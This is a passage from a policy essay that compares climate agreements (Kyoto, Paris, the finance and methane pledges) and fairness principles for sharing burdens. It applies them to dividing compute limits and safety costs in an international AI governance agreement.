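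Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions rose well above its limit. In December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal, as the treaty allowed, and left a year later, before it could be held accountable for its total emissions. Its environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The precise limit made Canada's failure obvious and may also have made leaving more attractive.

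World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012. China's emissions, which the protocol did not limit, roughly quadrupled. The countries that stayed in the protocol largely kept to their assigned shares, but too much of the world's emissions came from countries that had no share or had left for this to prevent the global rise.

One country's absence could weaken an AI agreement more than it would a climate agreement. Most of the AI computing power installed in recent years went to the United States, so if it refused the limits, they would miss most of the computing power they were meant to cover.

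### Whether Europe's success can be copied

A common reply to the European example is that EU members already shared institutions, money and courts, and Phylipsen and Blok largely agree about the institutions and the money. Members could negotiate at regular meetings, and the rotating presidency was responsible for producing a proposal. The EU was also committed to narrowing the income gap between its members, and since 1994 a special fund had paid for transport and environmental projects in the poorer ones. Richer governments would have found it hard to justify supporting growth in Portugal with that money while refusing to let its emissions rise.

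The triptych was less successful elsewhere. Researchers used versions of it to study how to divide targets among all countries, among regions in Canada and among provinces in China, but none of these exercises led to an agreement based on the method. Phylipsen and Blok say that political power determined the regional shares in the end, and they blame the lack of a process that brought negotiators and analysts together.

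Courts explain only part of Europe's success under Kyoto. EU governments agreed on their shares in 1997 and 1998, years before those shares became EU law, so the threat of a lawsuit can't have produced the agreement, though it may have helped members keep to it. When Japan and Switzerland exceeded their limits, they paid to make up the difference even though EU courts had no authority over them. The protocol's own penalty was to deduct the excess, plus 30%, from a country's next allowance, which had little effect on a country that refused to accept another limit.

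Buying allowances to cover their excess emissions was also fairly cheap for the nine countries, because their combined excess was only around 1% of the emissions the protocol capped each year and plenty of spare allowances were for sale. Canada, which faced a much larger bill, withdrew from the protocol.

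## Climate targets that each country sets for itself

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would bind all the large economies, and many submitted their own targets instead. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party, rich or poor, now sets its own target. Governments also adopted joint targets for climate aid and methane but never divided them among themselves.

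### The parts of the Paris Agreement

The parties to the Paris Agreement share the goal of holding global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement does not assign each country a share of this goal, but it requires each one to submit a new nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years.

Each government decides what to put in its NDC. One country can promise to halve its total emissions, another to cut its emissions per dollar of GDP, and a third to do more if foreign donors pay. Such promises are hard to compare. If the second country cuts its emissions per dollar by 30% while its economy grows by 60%, its emissions rise by 12%.

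A country that starts with a weak target can easily comply with the duty to make each NDC more demanding than the last. Suppose a country is on course to emit 100 million tonnes a year without any new policy. It promises to stay below 120 million, and five years later, below 110 million. The second target is stricter, but the country can meet both without any new policy.

Some countries set targets that are weaker than their existing policies. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, disregards a target if it allows more emissions than the project expects from existing policies, according to its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Russia and Turkey submitted new pledges that appear less ambitious than their current energy policies, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

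The final draft of the Paris Agreement stated that developed countries "shall" take the lead by cutting their total emissions. On the last day of the conference, American officials objected, because a binding duty of that kind would probably have needed the Senate's consent. An official then read out a list of technical corrections, one of which changed "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

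Every five years the parties also assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call on all parties to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels. The second is due in 2028, although National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that the timing of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's next scientific assessment is uncertain, which could complicate the stocktake.

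| Part | Who owes it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Temperature goal** | No party by itself | Nothing that others could attribute to one party |
| **Submitting an NDC** | Each party | Missing the five-yearly deadline |
| **Content of the NDC** | Each party, which chooses its own target | A target far below what the party could do, though the treaty sets no minimum |
| **Progression** | Each party | A target weaker than the last, if the two are comparable |
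| **Measures at home** | Each party | Making no serious effort |
| **Global stocktake** | All parties together | Nothing that others could attribute to one party |

A committee of twelve experts can consider the case of a party that hasn't submitted an NDC, but it can't punish that party. The Seoul commitments for AI companies are similar in that each company sets and publishes its own thresholds, but they include no stocktake. Adding one would be hard because companies' definitions of intolerable risk can't be summed the way countries' tonnes of carbon dioxide can.

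### What the national targets add up to

New NDCs with targets for 2035 were due in 2025. By 30 September that year, only 60 parties, which produce 63% of the world's emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* (2025). By October 2026, about two thirds of countries had submitted theirs. The others missed the clearest deadline in the agreement, and anyone can look up which countries they are.

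The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up the pledges every year and compares the total with what the temperature goal requires. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary of UNEP's latest report, from October 2026. If countries fully carry out their NDCs, world emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% lower than in 2025. They would have to be 45% lower to follow the best path still available, on which warming exceeds 1.5°C but falls back to it by 2100. The difference is 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of what the world emitted in 2025. To stay below 2°C, countries would have to cut 6 billion tonnes more than they have promised.

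The UN climate secretariat calculates future emissions itself, from the documents that governments formally submit. In its November 2025 update, which covered 113 parties, it estimated that emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below their 2019 level.

The gap of 16 billion tonnes would be 25 billion if UNEP still used its old benchmark, a path on which warming exceeded 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C. Countries have emitted too much for that path to remain possible, so UNEP now uses one on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and people then remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100. This more lenient benchmark makes the gap 9 billion tonnes smaller without any country having pledged further cuts.

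Analysts estimate the warming that pledges would lead to by adding up the targets, assuming that governments make similar efforts after the target dates, and using climate models. UNEP reports the level of warming that the world has a 66% chance of staying below.

| Projection for 2100 | Current policies | If countries meet their NDCs |
|---|---|---|
| **UNEP, 2024** | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| **UNEP, 2025** | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
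| **UNEP, 2026** | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| **Climate Action Tracker, November 2026** | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP expects warming of about 2.1°C if countries also meet their promises to reach net-zero emissions, usually around mid-century (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Those promises are the easiest to make because most of the politicians who make them will have left office before the deadlines.

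A month after UNEP published these figures, governments met at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, and adopted dozens of decisions on separate matters but no overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, and that the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected.

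Participants disagree about who caused the failure. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for insisting on wording about fossil fuels in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy network that sides with developing countries. The EU said it could not support a text that weakened earlier commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Either way, a country does not breach any duty by withholding its consent at such a conference.

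The parties also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, the characteristics every national target should have. Common features would make it easier to compare targets and notice a weak one. The question now passes to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

### How much of the improvement the agreement caused

At the time of the Paris conference, projections put warming at 3–3.5°C by the end of the century, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. They have since fallen by roughly half a degree, partly because of changes in method. In *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), for example, UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that year's drop to new calculation methods.

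UNEP claims that the agreement played a key role in lowering the projections, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports. In e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, agrees that it "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". The agreement could do this because a deadline forces a ministry to draft a target, officials then need policies to meet it, and investors get an idea of how the rules are likely to change. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions.

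That finding is good evidence that climate policies work, but governments might have adopted many of them without the agreement. Solar power has grown seven times faster since 2015 than forecasters expected. Targets probably helped, but the price of solar panels had been falling for decades, German subsidies had created a mass market in the 2000s, and Chinese factories were already producing panels on a huge scale. Cheap panels also made ambitious targets less expensive, so the technology may have partly shaped the pledges. If forecasters in 2015 were too pessimistic about solar power, their projections would have fallen anyway.

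Researchers can't find out whether the agreement caused the improvement by comparing members with non-members, because almost every country joined. The timing of the improvement offers some evidence. If the five-yearly cycle were making targets stricter, projected warming should fall after each round. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective progress has essentially stalled for five years, and that the round of targets for 2035 left its projection at 2.6°C. UNEP concluded in 2025 that the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle". The agreement may well have helped in its first years, when governments were setting their first targets and choosing dates for net zero, but the evidence that its review cycle keeps raising ambition is much weaker.

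### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had also left in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. According to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*, 194 parties remain. The Nation Thailand reported that the State Department said in 2025 that environmental agreements must not place undue burdens on the United States. But the United States had set its own target under President Biden, a 61% cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2035. Letting countries choose their own targets therefore doesn't guarantee that they will stay, since a new government may reject what the last one chose.

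Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets from the total adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP's report projects that changes in American policy will make emissions in 2030 almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the previous administration's policies, and its lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects this to add about 0.1°C by 2100, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution Is 'Trump's Real Legacy'* (2026). The two warming estimates overlap, so adding them together would count some of the warming twice. Repealing domestic subsidies and regulations would have raised emissions even if the United States had remained a party.

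The withdrawal also made countries collectively appear closer to meeting the remaining pledges. UNEP measures how far current policies fall short of countries' pledges, and Mail & Guardian notes that this shortfall narrowed in 2026 largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge with a projection based on American policies. Suppose country A pledges to emit no more than 50 but is heading for 80, and country B pledges no more than 90 but is heading for 95. Their combined shortfall is 35. If A withdraws and analysts replace its pledge with the projected 80, the shortfall drops to 5, though neither country emits any less.

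UNEP calculated in 2025 that the rest of the world would have to cut another two billion tonnes a year to make up for growing American emissions, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. The Paris Agreement has no rule for dividing that extra cut among its 194 parties, so each can keep its existing target and none would be responsible for the difference.

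### The 100 billion dollars

At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries jointly promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, but they never agreed on how much each would pay. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide money but doesn't specify how much.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks the total. By its count, the donors mobilised 83.3 billion dollars in 2020, 16.7 billion short of the goal, and first met it in 2022, two years late, with 115.9 billion. Despite the 2020 shortfall, no donor had failed to pay a sum it had promised.

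| Counted towards the goal in 2022 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Grants and loans directly from governments | 41.0 |
| Money from development banks and international funds, as far as the OECD credits it to developed countries | 50.6 |
| Private investment that public money attracted | 21.9 |
| Export credits | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **115.9** |

Loans made up about 70% of the public money, and the OECD counts them at face value. If one donor gives 100 million dollars and another lends 100 million and is repaid with interest, the OECD counts 100 million from each. The charity Oxfam estimated that the support given in 2022 was worth no more than 35 billion dollars to the countries receiving it. The OECD's and Oxfam's figures can both be correct, because donors and recipients had never agreed on what counted as a contribution.

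The British think tank ODI later estimated how much of the 100 billion each developed country should have paid, based on the average of its shares of the group's income, population and past emissions. It put the American share above 40 billion and found that the United States had provided about a fifth of that amount in 2021. Several European donors, including France, Germany and Norway, had given more than their shares.

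These estimates show where most of the missing money would have come from under a reasonable formula, and campaigners can use them to press governments. But the United States never accepted ODI's formula or any other, so it hasn't broken a promise to follow one. The ranking also depends on how researchers count loans. France and Japan provide much of their money as loans, so they look less generous if researchers count only grants, or count only the grant element of each loan.

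### Who is to pay the 300 billion

At Baku in November 2024, governments replaced the old goal with a new one of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035. Developed countries are to "take the lead", but the text again does not set each country's share. Developed countries had also wanted contributions from richer countries that the UN climate system still classes as developing, such as China and Saudi Arabia, but the final text only encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily. The same decision calls on "all actors" to work together towards 1.3 trillion dollars a year, with even less indication of who should pay.

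The new goal also lets governments count more of the climate lending by development banks. Rich and poor countries own these banks together, and the OECD credited only part of the lending to developed countries. Under the Baku decision, governments can choose to count all of it. If a bank lends 10 billion dollars and developed countries account for 60% of its resources, the amount that counts can rise from 6 to 10 billion without any government paying more.

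Governments also promised in 2025 to triple the money for adaptation, which means helping people cope with climate change, by 2035. At COP31 they failed to agree on a baseline or a clear way to track progress, according to Mail & Guardian. A baseline of 30 billion dollars a year would make the target 90 billion, while one of 40 billion would make it 120 billion, and a donor could choose whichever baseline suited it best. Ghana's minister, speaking for the African negotiators, criticised the failed draft for leaving the baseline open.

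### The methane pledge

Methane traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide but stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly. In November 2021 the United States and the EU launched the Global Methane Pledge, whose members aim to cut the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. The EU and 159 countries have joined, but China, India and Russia, which are among the largest emitters, have not.

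Each member agrees to "take voluntary actions to contribute to a collective effort". The 30% cut applies to global emissions, not to those of any one member or of the members as a group. The members produce a little over half of the total, so if emissions elsewhere stayed the same, they would have to cut theirs by nearly 60% to meet the goal. The pledge includes no method for dividing that cut among them.

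The latest official assessment, UNEP's *Global Methane Status Report* (November 2025), projects that under existing laws, methane emissions in 2030 will be about 5% above the 2020 level. If countries carried out all the plans they had announced by mid-2025, emissions would fall by about 8%. Existing technology, such as equipment for finding and repairing leaks in gas pipelines, could cut them by up to 32%. Emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023, according to Climate Action Tracker.

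Even if the world misses the goal, nobody will be able to say that a particular member broke the pledge. A country whose emissions rose by 20% could cite a training course for farmers as its voluntary action and argue that the others should have cut more. Common Dreams reports that the United States has rolled back its methane rules, but even this isn't clearly a breach, because the pledge doesn't oblige any member to keep a particular rule.

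### The three forms compared

| | Assigned targets (Kyoto) | Self-chosen targets (Paris) | Joint numbers without shares (finance, methane) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | 36 of the 38 countries with limits took part fully | 194 parties, after the United States left | Developed countries for finance; 159 countries and the EU for methane |
| **Clarity of breach** | High, because outsiders can calculate each country's excess | High for a missing NDC, low for a weak one | No party can be in clear breach |
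| **Ambition** | About 5% below 1990, with generous limits for some countries | 11–15% below 2025 by 2035, where 45% is needed | High on paper: 100 and then 300 billion dollars; 30% less methane |
| **Results** | All 36 complied, some by buying allowances; world emissions rose | Projected warming fell after 2015 but has since stalled | Finance goal met two years late; methane still rising |

Governments can most easily announce a large collective target when none of them has to deliver a specific share of it. When they had to accept individual limits at Kyoto, several bargained for easier ones. The table cannot show which form of commitment works best, because governments used each for a different problem. Lending money costs less than closing coal mines, and the Kyoto limits never applied to most of the world's people.

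The finance goal is the best evidence that a joint target can work without being divided into national shares. Only about two dozen donors were responsible for it, and the OECD published a total that recipients could use to criticize them. The methane pledge has more than six times as many members, and a country that does little attracts hardly any attention. There are so few frontier AI developers that the states hosting them would also be a small group. But Germany could make up for a missing American contribution by paying more, whereas one state's restraint cannot undo another's release of a dangerous model.

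## Principles for deciding a fair share

ODI averaged each country's shares of income, population and past emissions to estimate what each donor should have paid towards the 100 billion dollars. Each measure reflects a different idea of fairness, and a donor could accept one and reject the others. Climate researchers and philosophers have argued about these ideas for more than thirty years, and some apply to AI much better than others.

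### Five principles and their formulas

*Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Dooley, Holz and colleagues, 2021) identifies four principles that recur in climate talks: responsibility, capacity, equality and need. A fifth, known as grandfathering, lets everyone keep their current share. The name comes from laws in the American South after the Civil War that exempted men from new voting tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote, which in practice meant white men.

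| Principle | Reason behind it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility** | Those who caused a problem should deal with it | Share of the cost = own past emissions ÷ everyone's past emissions |
| **Capacity** | Those who can afford more should do more | Share of the cost = own income ÷ everyone's income |
| **Equality** | Every person has the same worth | Share of the permitted total = own population ÷ world population |
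| **Need** | Nobody should give up basic necessities | Reserve enough for basic needs, then divide the rest by another rule |
| **Grandfathering** | People have built their lives around present use | Share of the permitted total = own present use ÷ everyone's present use |

A share based on responsibility depends on when the count begins. Britain industrialised early, so its share of past emissions is much larger if counted from 1850 than from 1990. Britain could object that nobody in 1850 knew about global warming, and a poorer country could answer that Britain is still rich because of the fossil fuels it burned.

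Dooley and colleagues think equal emissions per person is a poor way to apply the principle of equality, which may look like the most neutral of the five. People value emissions only for what they make possible, such as heating and transport, and some need more of them than others to live equally well. A family that depends on coal, for example, has to use part of its allowance to heat its home, unlike a family with cheap hydroelectric power.

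### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase that combines several principles. "Common" means that every country has a duty, and "differentiated" means that the duties differ. The phrase doesn't specify how much weight to give to past emissions or present wealth.

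The convention applied the principle by listing the developed countries in an annex, and the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for countries on that list. A list is easy to apply, but it goes out of date. Singapore and South Korea have become rich since 1992 and are still not in the annex.

The Paris Agreement kept the phrase and added "in the light of different national circumstances", words the United States and China had agreed on in 2014. Each country now judges its own circumstances. Few have said which principle or formula they used, and most have declared their targets "fair and ambitious", as Robiou du Pont, Jeffery and colleagues (2017) point out in *Equitable mitigation to achieve the Paris Agreement goals*.

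### What the formulas give for real countries

Robiou du Pont and colleagues took paths for global emissions that would probably keep warming below 2°C and calculated every country's share in five ways, based on different principles. The first set stricter limits for countries with a high income per person. The second moved gradually towards equal emissions per person. The third equalised total emissions per person over time, so countries with high past emissions got less. The fourth combined income, past emissions and need, and the fifth was grandfathering.

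The results varied widely. China's emissions in 2030 could be anywhere from 59% below their 2010 level to 6% above it, and the EU's from 62% to 5% below. The EU's 5% figure came from grandfathering, which applied the 5% cut required in world emissions to every country. The EU's pledge satisfied three of the five approaches, India's two and China's none.

Seventeen researchers, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Henry Shue, objected mainly to the inclusion of grandfathering among the five approaches (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018, *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries*). Grandfathering would allow an American nine times the emissions of an Indian, and a European four times. Robiou du Pont and colleagues had acknowledged that no government openly supports it, but included it because many developed countries follow it in practice. Kartha and colleagues argued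 that this political reality is no reason to call the approach fair.

Two of the other approaches also included grandfathering, because they started from present emissions and moved gradually to a different rule. Suppose a rich country has 20% of the world's people and 80% of its emissions, and the world may emit 100 units in the first decade, 50 in the second and 10 in the third. A formula divides the first decade's units by present emissions, the second's by an even mix of present emissions and population, and the third's equally per person. The rich country gets 80 units, then 25, then 2, for a total of 107 out of 160. It receives two thirds of the total under a formula named after equality, because most of the emissions occur before the shares become equal. Kartha and colleagues estimated that such transitions grandfathered nearly half of the remaining emissions in the approaches that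 used them.

They also noted that the study left out a category based on responsibility alone. They wanted researchers to consider other ideas, such as separating emissions for survival from emissions for luxury, and acknowledged that all of these would favour poorer countries. Their alternative is therefore no more neutral than the study, and they don't claim that it is.

Dooley and colleagues extended the criticism to sixteen studies and found that ten were presented as free of value judgements. Sixteen of the paper's eighteen authors had also signed the 2018 comment, so it is not really independent support. The paper does add a useful rule about which principles can be averaged. Responsibility and capacity can be, since a country can sensibly pay partly for what it caused and partly according to what it can afford, but a guaranteed minimum for the poor can't be averaged with grandfathering,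 because grandfathering takes away what the minimum guarantees.

Robiou du Pont and colleagues had already said that an average isn't necessarily fair but can represent a political compromise. That seems right, provided nobody uses the average to grade countries on fairness. Grandfathering also has a few philosophical defenders. Luc Bovens argued in 2011 for a limited version, based on John Locke's idea that people can acquire a claim to something unowned by making use of it.

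Part of the criticism has since gained support. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the 2017 study, shows that paths starting from present emissions reward past inaction, and do so more each time researchers update them. Its method applies the chosen principle immediately. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) estimates international payments for emission cuts in 2030 at between 0.5 and 7.4 trillion dollars.

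### How well the principles fit AI

The principle of responsibility changes most when it is applied to AI. Much of the carbon dioxide that factories emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, but a training run does no lasting damage by itself. The danger comes from models that people are using now or will build next. Models with public weights are a partial exception, because nobody can recall the copies. A fair division would therefore depend on the risk each party is creating, and a country that led the field ten years ago and then stopped would have little obligation.

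The sources of AI risk are also easier to identify than those of climate change. Billions of people drive cars and heat their homes, whereas a few companies in two countries build nearly all frontier models. If shares followed installed computing power, the United States would bear about 72% of the cost and China about 10%, based on Epoch's estimates. But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm whoever emits it, a unit of compute can create more or less risk depending on who uses it. A careful laboratory may create less risk than a careless one with a tenth of its chips, but dividing the cost by compute would not reduce its share to reflect this.

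The principle of capacity carries over easily to AI safety when the obligation is financial. Other work depends on expertise, and a rich government without specialists can't test a model properly, however much it is willing to spend.

Equal entitlement is harder to defend for compute than for the atmosphere. It is natural to think everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere because nobody made it, whereas companies designed, built and paid for the chips. Dooley and colleagues' objection to equal emissions applies even more strongly to compute, because a nurse in Malawi may benefit greatly from using a good medical model and not at all from a one-in-eight-billion share of the right to train one. Equal access to AI's benefits, or equal protection from its dangers, is a more plausible goal.

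The principle of need supports a similar conclusion. Blomquist and colleagues say that safety requirements should not unduly limit the use of AI against poverty. That is a good reason to exempt a small company building a crop-disease detector from expensive audits, but it gives little support for letting a poor country train a dangerous model, since hardly anyone's basic needs depend on having the world's largest model.

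Grandfathering is practical in that the leaders might accept it, but late entrants have reason to fear a freeze that would keep them behind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did something similar by recognising five nuclear-weapon states and forbidding all other members to acquire nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory, never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A freeze also gives everyone a reason to expand before it begins, which works against the purpose of a safety agreement.

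### Three parties under one ceiling

Suppose three parties use 100 units of frontier compute between them and agree not to exceed that total. A uses 75 units, B 20 and C 5. A has 10% of their combined population, B 40% and C 50%.

| Key | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present use** | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| **Equal shares per person** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Even mix of the two** | 42.5 | 30 | 27.5 |

Under the first key, nobody has to change anything. Under the second, A must give up 65 of its 75 units, while B can double its use and C can increase its use tenfold. The only basis for choosing 50% in the mix is that it lies in the middle, though the result looks like a reasonable compromise. If present use has a weight of *w*, A gets 10 + 65*w* units. Each additional percentage point of weight gives A another 0.65 units, so the negotiators would argue about *w* instead of the shares.

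If the parties could trade, A might buy 20 units from B and 45 from C. Everyone would then use as much compute as before, and the equal shares would have transferred money from A to B and C without moving any chips. Shares based on present use give each party a reason to increase its use before it is measured. If C doubled its use to 10 units just before the parties measured it, the total would be 105 and C's share of the ceiling would rise from 5 to about 9.5 units.

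Unlike with emissions, the division itself also affects safety. Suppose it takes 25 units to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under present use, only A can train one. Under equal shares, B and C can but A can't. Under the mix, the compromise that seems fairest to many people, all three can, even though the total is the same in every row. An allocation key for frontier compute therefore can't be judged by its fairness alone.

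### Dividing a bill instead

The parties now set up a safety fund of $100 million to pay for inspectors and research. A has 10 million people and an income per person of $50,000, B has 40 million people and $8,750, and C has 50 million people and $3,000. A therefore has half of their combined income, B has 35% and C has 15%.

| Key for the fund (million dollars) | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
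| **Compute** | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| **Income** | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| **Income above $5,000 per person** | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| **Equal shares per person** | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The third row adds the principle of need to capacity by leaving the first $5,000 of each person's income out of the calculation. C's average income is below that line, so it pays nothing. (A more exact version would look at individuals, so that rich people in C would count.)

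When the parties were dividing the right to compute, A wanted present use as the key because it gave A 75 units. With a bill to divide instead, the same key would make A pay 75 million, so A would prefer equal shares per person, which it found unacceptable before. B and C would switch from equal shares to present use. Equal shares gave C half of the compute but would now give it half of the bill.

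The parties may still be arguing in good faith, since a principle can suit one purpose and not another. Charging parties according to their compute follows from responsibility for the risk, whereas setting their compute limits according to present use is grandfathering. But in AI both use the same measurement, so A would have to explain why its 75% share entitles it to most of the compute but does not oblige it to pay most of the costs. If the parties negotiated the ceiling and the fund together, A could accept the larger bill in exchange for keeping more of its compute.

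### Proposals for different duties in AI

The most explicit proposal along these lines is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and those who contributed or commented included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

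One proposal starts from the complaint that developing countries bear the burden of complying with rules they had little part in writing. Only 7 of the 193 UN member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives that a UN body examined, and 118 took part in none. The proposal calls for a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", in which a country's duties depend on its level of development, technological capacity and existing ability to govern AI. The "technologically leading developers" would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and those affected by the models would have the right to supervise them.

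The proposal also divides duties among companies. Developers of frontier systems would have to make them safe and transparent during design, while companies that deploy AI would assess the risks of each application. For poorer countries, it suggests development funds, technology transfer, and loans with easier repayment for borrowers that meet agreed targets. According to the proposal, AI chips cost 10 to 30 times as much in Africa as in developed countries, relative to income, so a duty that requires a lot of computing would be far more expensive there.

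The proposal assigns the hardest work to those who create the risk and know most about it, which fits both responsibility and capacity. But it doesn't define "leading", by compute or anything else, or list who would qualify. It also gives no weights for the three criteria, no sum for the funds and no dates. The weights matter for China, which is one of the two leading countries in AI but has a far lower income per person than the United States. Its duties could be heavy or moderate depending on which criterion counts more. The proposal also doesn't specify what the right to supervise includes. Kenya, for example, might be entitled to read an American company's test results, to order new tests, or only to ask questions.

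The proposal cites common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents. Neither offers a good way to decide which countries belong in which group. Since 1992, governments have added only a few European countries to the climate convention's list, and WTO members declare for themselves whether they are developing. China still describes itself as a developing country at the WTO, though it said in September 2025 that it would not seek special treatment in new negotiations.

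Blomquist and colleagues take a similar position in more general terms, which is not surprising because Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on both papers. They warn that describing AI safety as everyone's responsibility must not make the leading developers and their governments less accountable. They deliberately avoid recommending specific policies, and they don't say what each state would owe either.

### When one party does not do its share

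Even a fair division leaves open what the other parties must do if one refuses to pay its share. Suppose three parties divide the safety fund by income above $5,000, so that A owes $75 million, B owes $25 million and C owes nothing. If A refuses to pay, B could cover the whole $100 million, but it would then pay four times its fair share. Philosophers call covering another party's unpaid share "taking up the slack", and they disagree about whether B must do it.

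Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that it need not. He sees helping others as a joint project in which one person's failure to contribute should not increase the demands on the rest. On his view, B never has to give up more than it would if everyone complied. It may have to spend its 25 million differently, for instance on the most urgent inspections, because the rest of the money is missing.

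David Miller reaches a similar conclusion in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). Once a group has divided a task fairly, justice requires each member to do its own part, and responsibility for any shortfall stays with those who caused it. B may have a humanitarian reason to pay more, which would be admirable, but nobody could force it to, and it would wrong no one by stopping at 25 million.

The standard counterexample to Murphy's view has two children drowning in a pond and two adults beside it. One adult walks away. The other pulls out one child, which is a fair half of the work, and goes home. Almost everyone thinks this is terrible. Murphy replies that we are reacting to the character of someone who could watch a child drown, not judging that the person broke a duty. Many readers will find that hard to accept, because it seems obvious that the adult should have saved the second child too.

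Anja Karnein gives a reason for that reaction in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). Unfairness between the rescuers gives the adult who stayed a complaint against the one who left, but the child has done nothing to lose its claim to help. If the adult who stayed stops at half, the child suffers for the other adult's failure. On this view, B should cover the fund if it can, and then pursue A for the 75 million.

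Murphy and Miller could answer that this leaves the most conscientious party with the largest bill, since B may never get its money back. Also, if A knows that B will always pay, A has even less reason to do so. Karnein's argument is nevertheless stronger where people are in immediate danger and the extra cost is bearable, because letting them suffer to teach A a lesson uses them as a means of putting pressure on A. It is weaker where the payments recur every year and A is watching how B responds. A treaty could limit the burden in advance, for example by capping each party's payment at one and a half times its own share. B would then pay 37.5 million, and the most important inspections could go ahead.

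All three philosophers discuss tasks that someone else can take over. Suppose instead that A breaks the ceiling on compute and uses 95 units. B and C could bring the total back to 100 by cutting their combined use from 25 units to 5. If the units were tonnes of carbon dioxide, that would repair the damage completely. With frontier compute, A would still have its larger model and fewer rivals able to test or match it. Under Karnein's argument, B and C have no reason to make such a cut, because it would not protect the people A has put at risk.

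## Thresholds, equal ceilings and national quotas for AI

The three parties that shared 100 units of compute had already agreed to set a joint total and divide it among themselves. They could more simply have imposed duties on anyone whose use reached a certain level, while still allowing use above it, or set the same maximum for everyone. Suppose again that A uses 75 units, B 20 and C 5.

| Form of limit | Rule | A | B | C |
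|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Anyone who uses more than 25 units must admit inspectors | Keeps 75, admits inspectors | No duty | No duty |
| **Equal ceiling** | Nobody may use more than 25 units | Gives up 50 | Can add 5 | Can add 20 |
| **Quotas** | A may use 50 units, B 30 and C 20 | Gives up 25 | Can add 10 | Can add 15 |

Under a threshold or an equal ceiling, the same number applies to every party, so nobody has to argue about shares. Quotas require an allocation key, which leads to disputes about fairness. But only quotas fix the total. A threshold sets no maximum, and an equal ceiling of 25 units limits three parties to 75 units in total but would let ten parties use 250.

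The right form of obligation therefore depends on which danger the parties want to prevent. If they are worried about a single very powerful model, a ceiling on the size of any one training run addresses that directly. They need quotas if they are worried about a total, such as the electricity that data centres use or the number of AI agents running at once.

### Missiles and battleships

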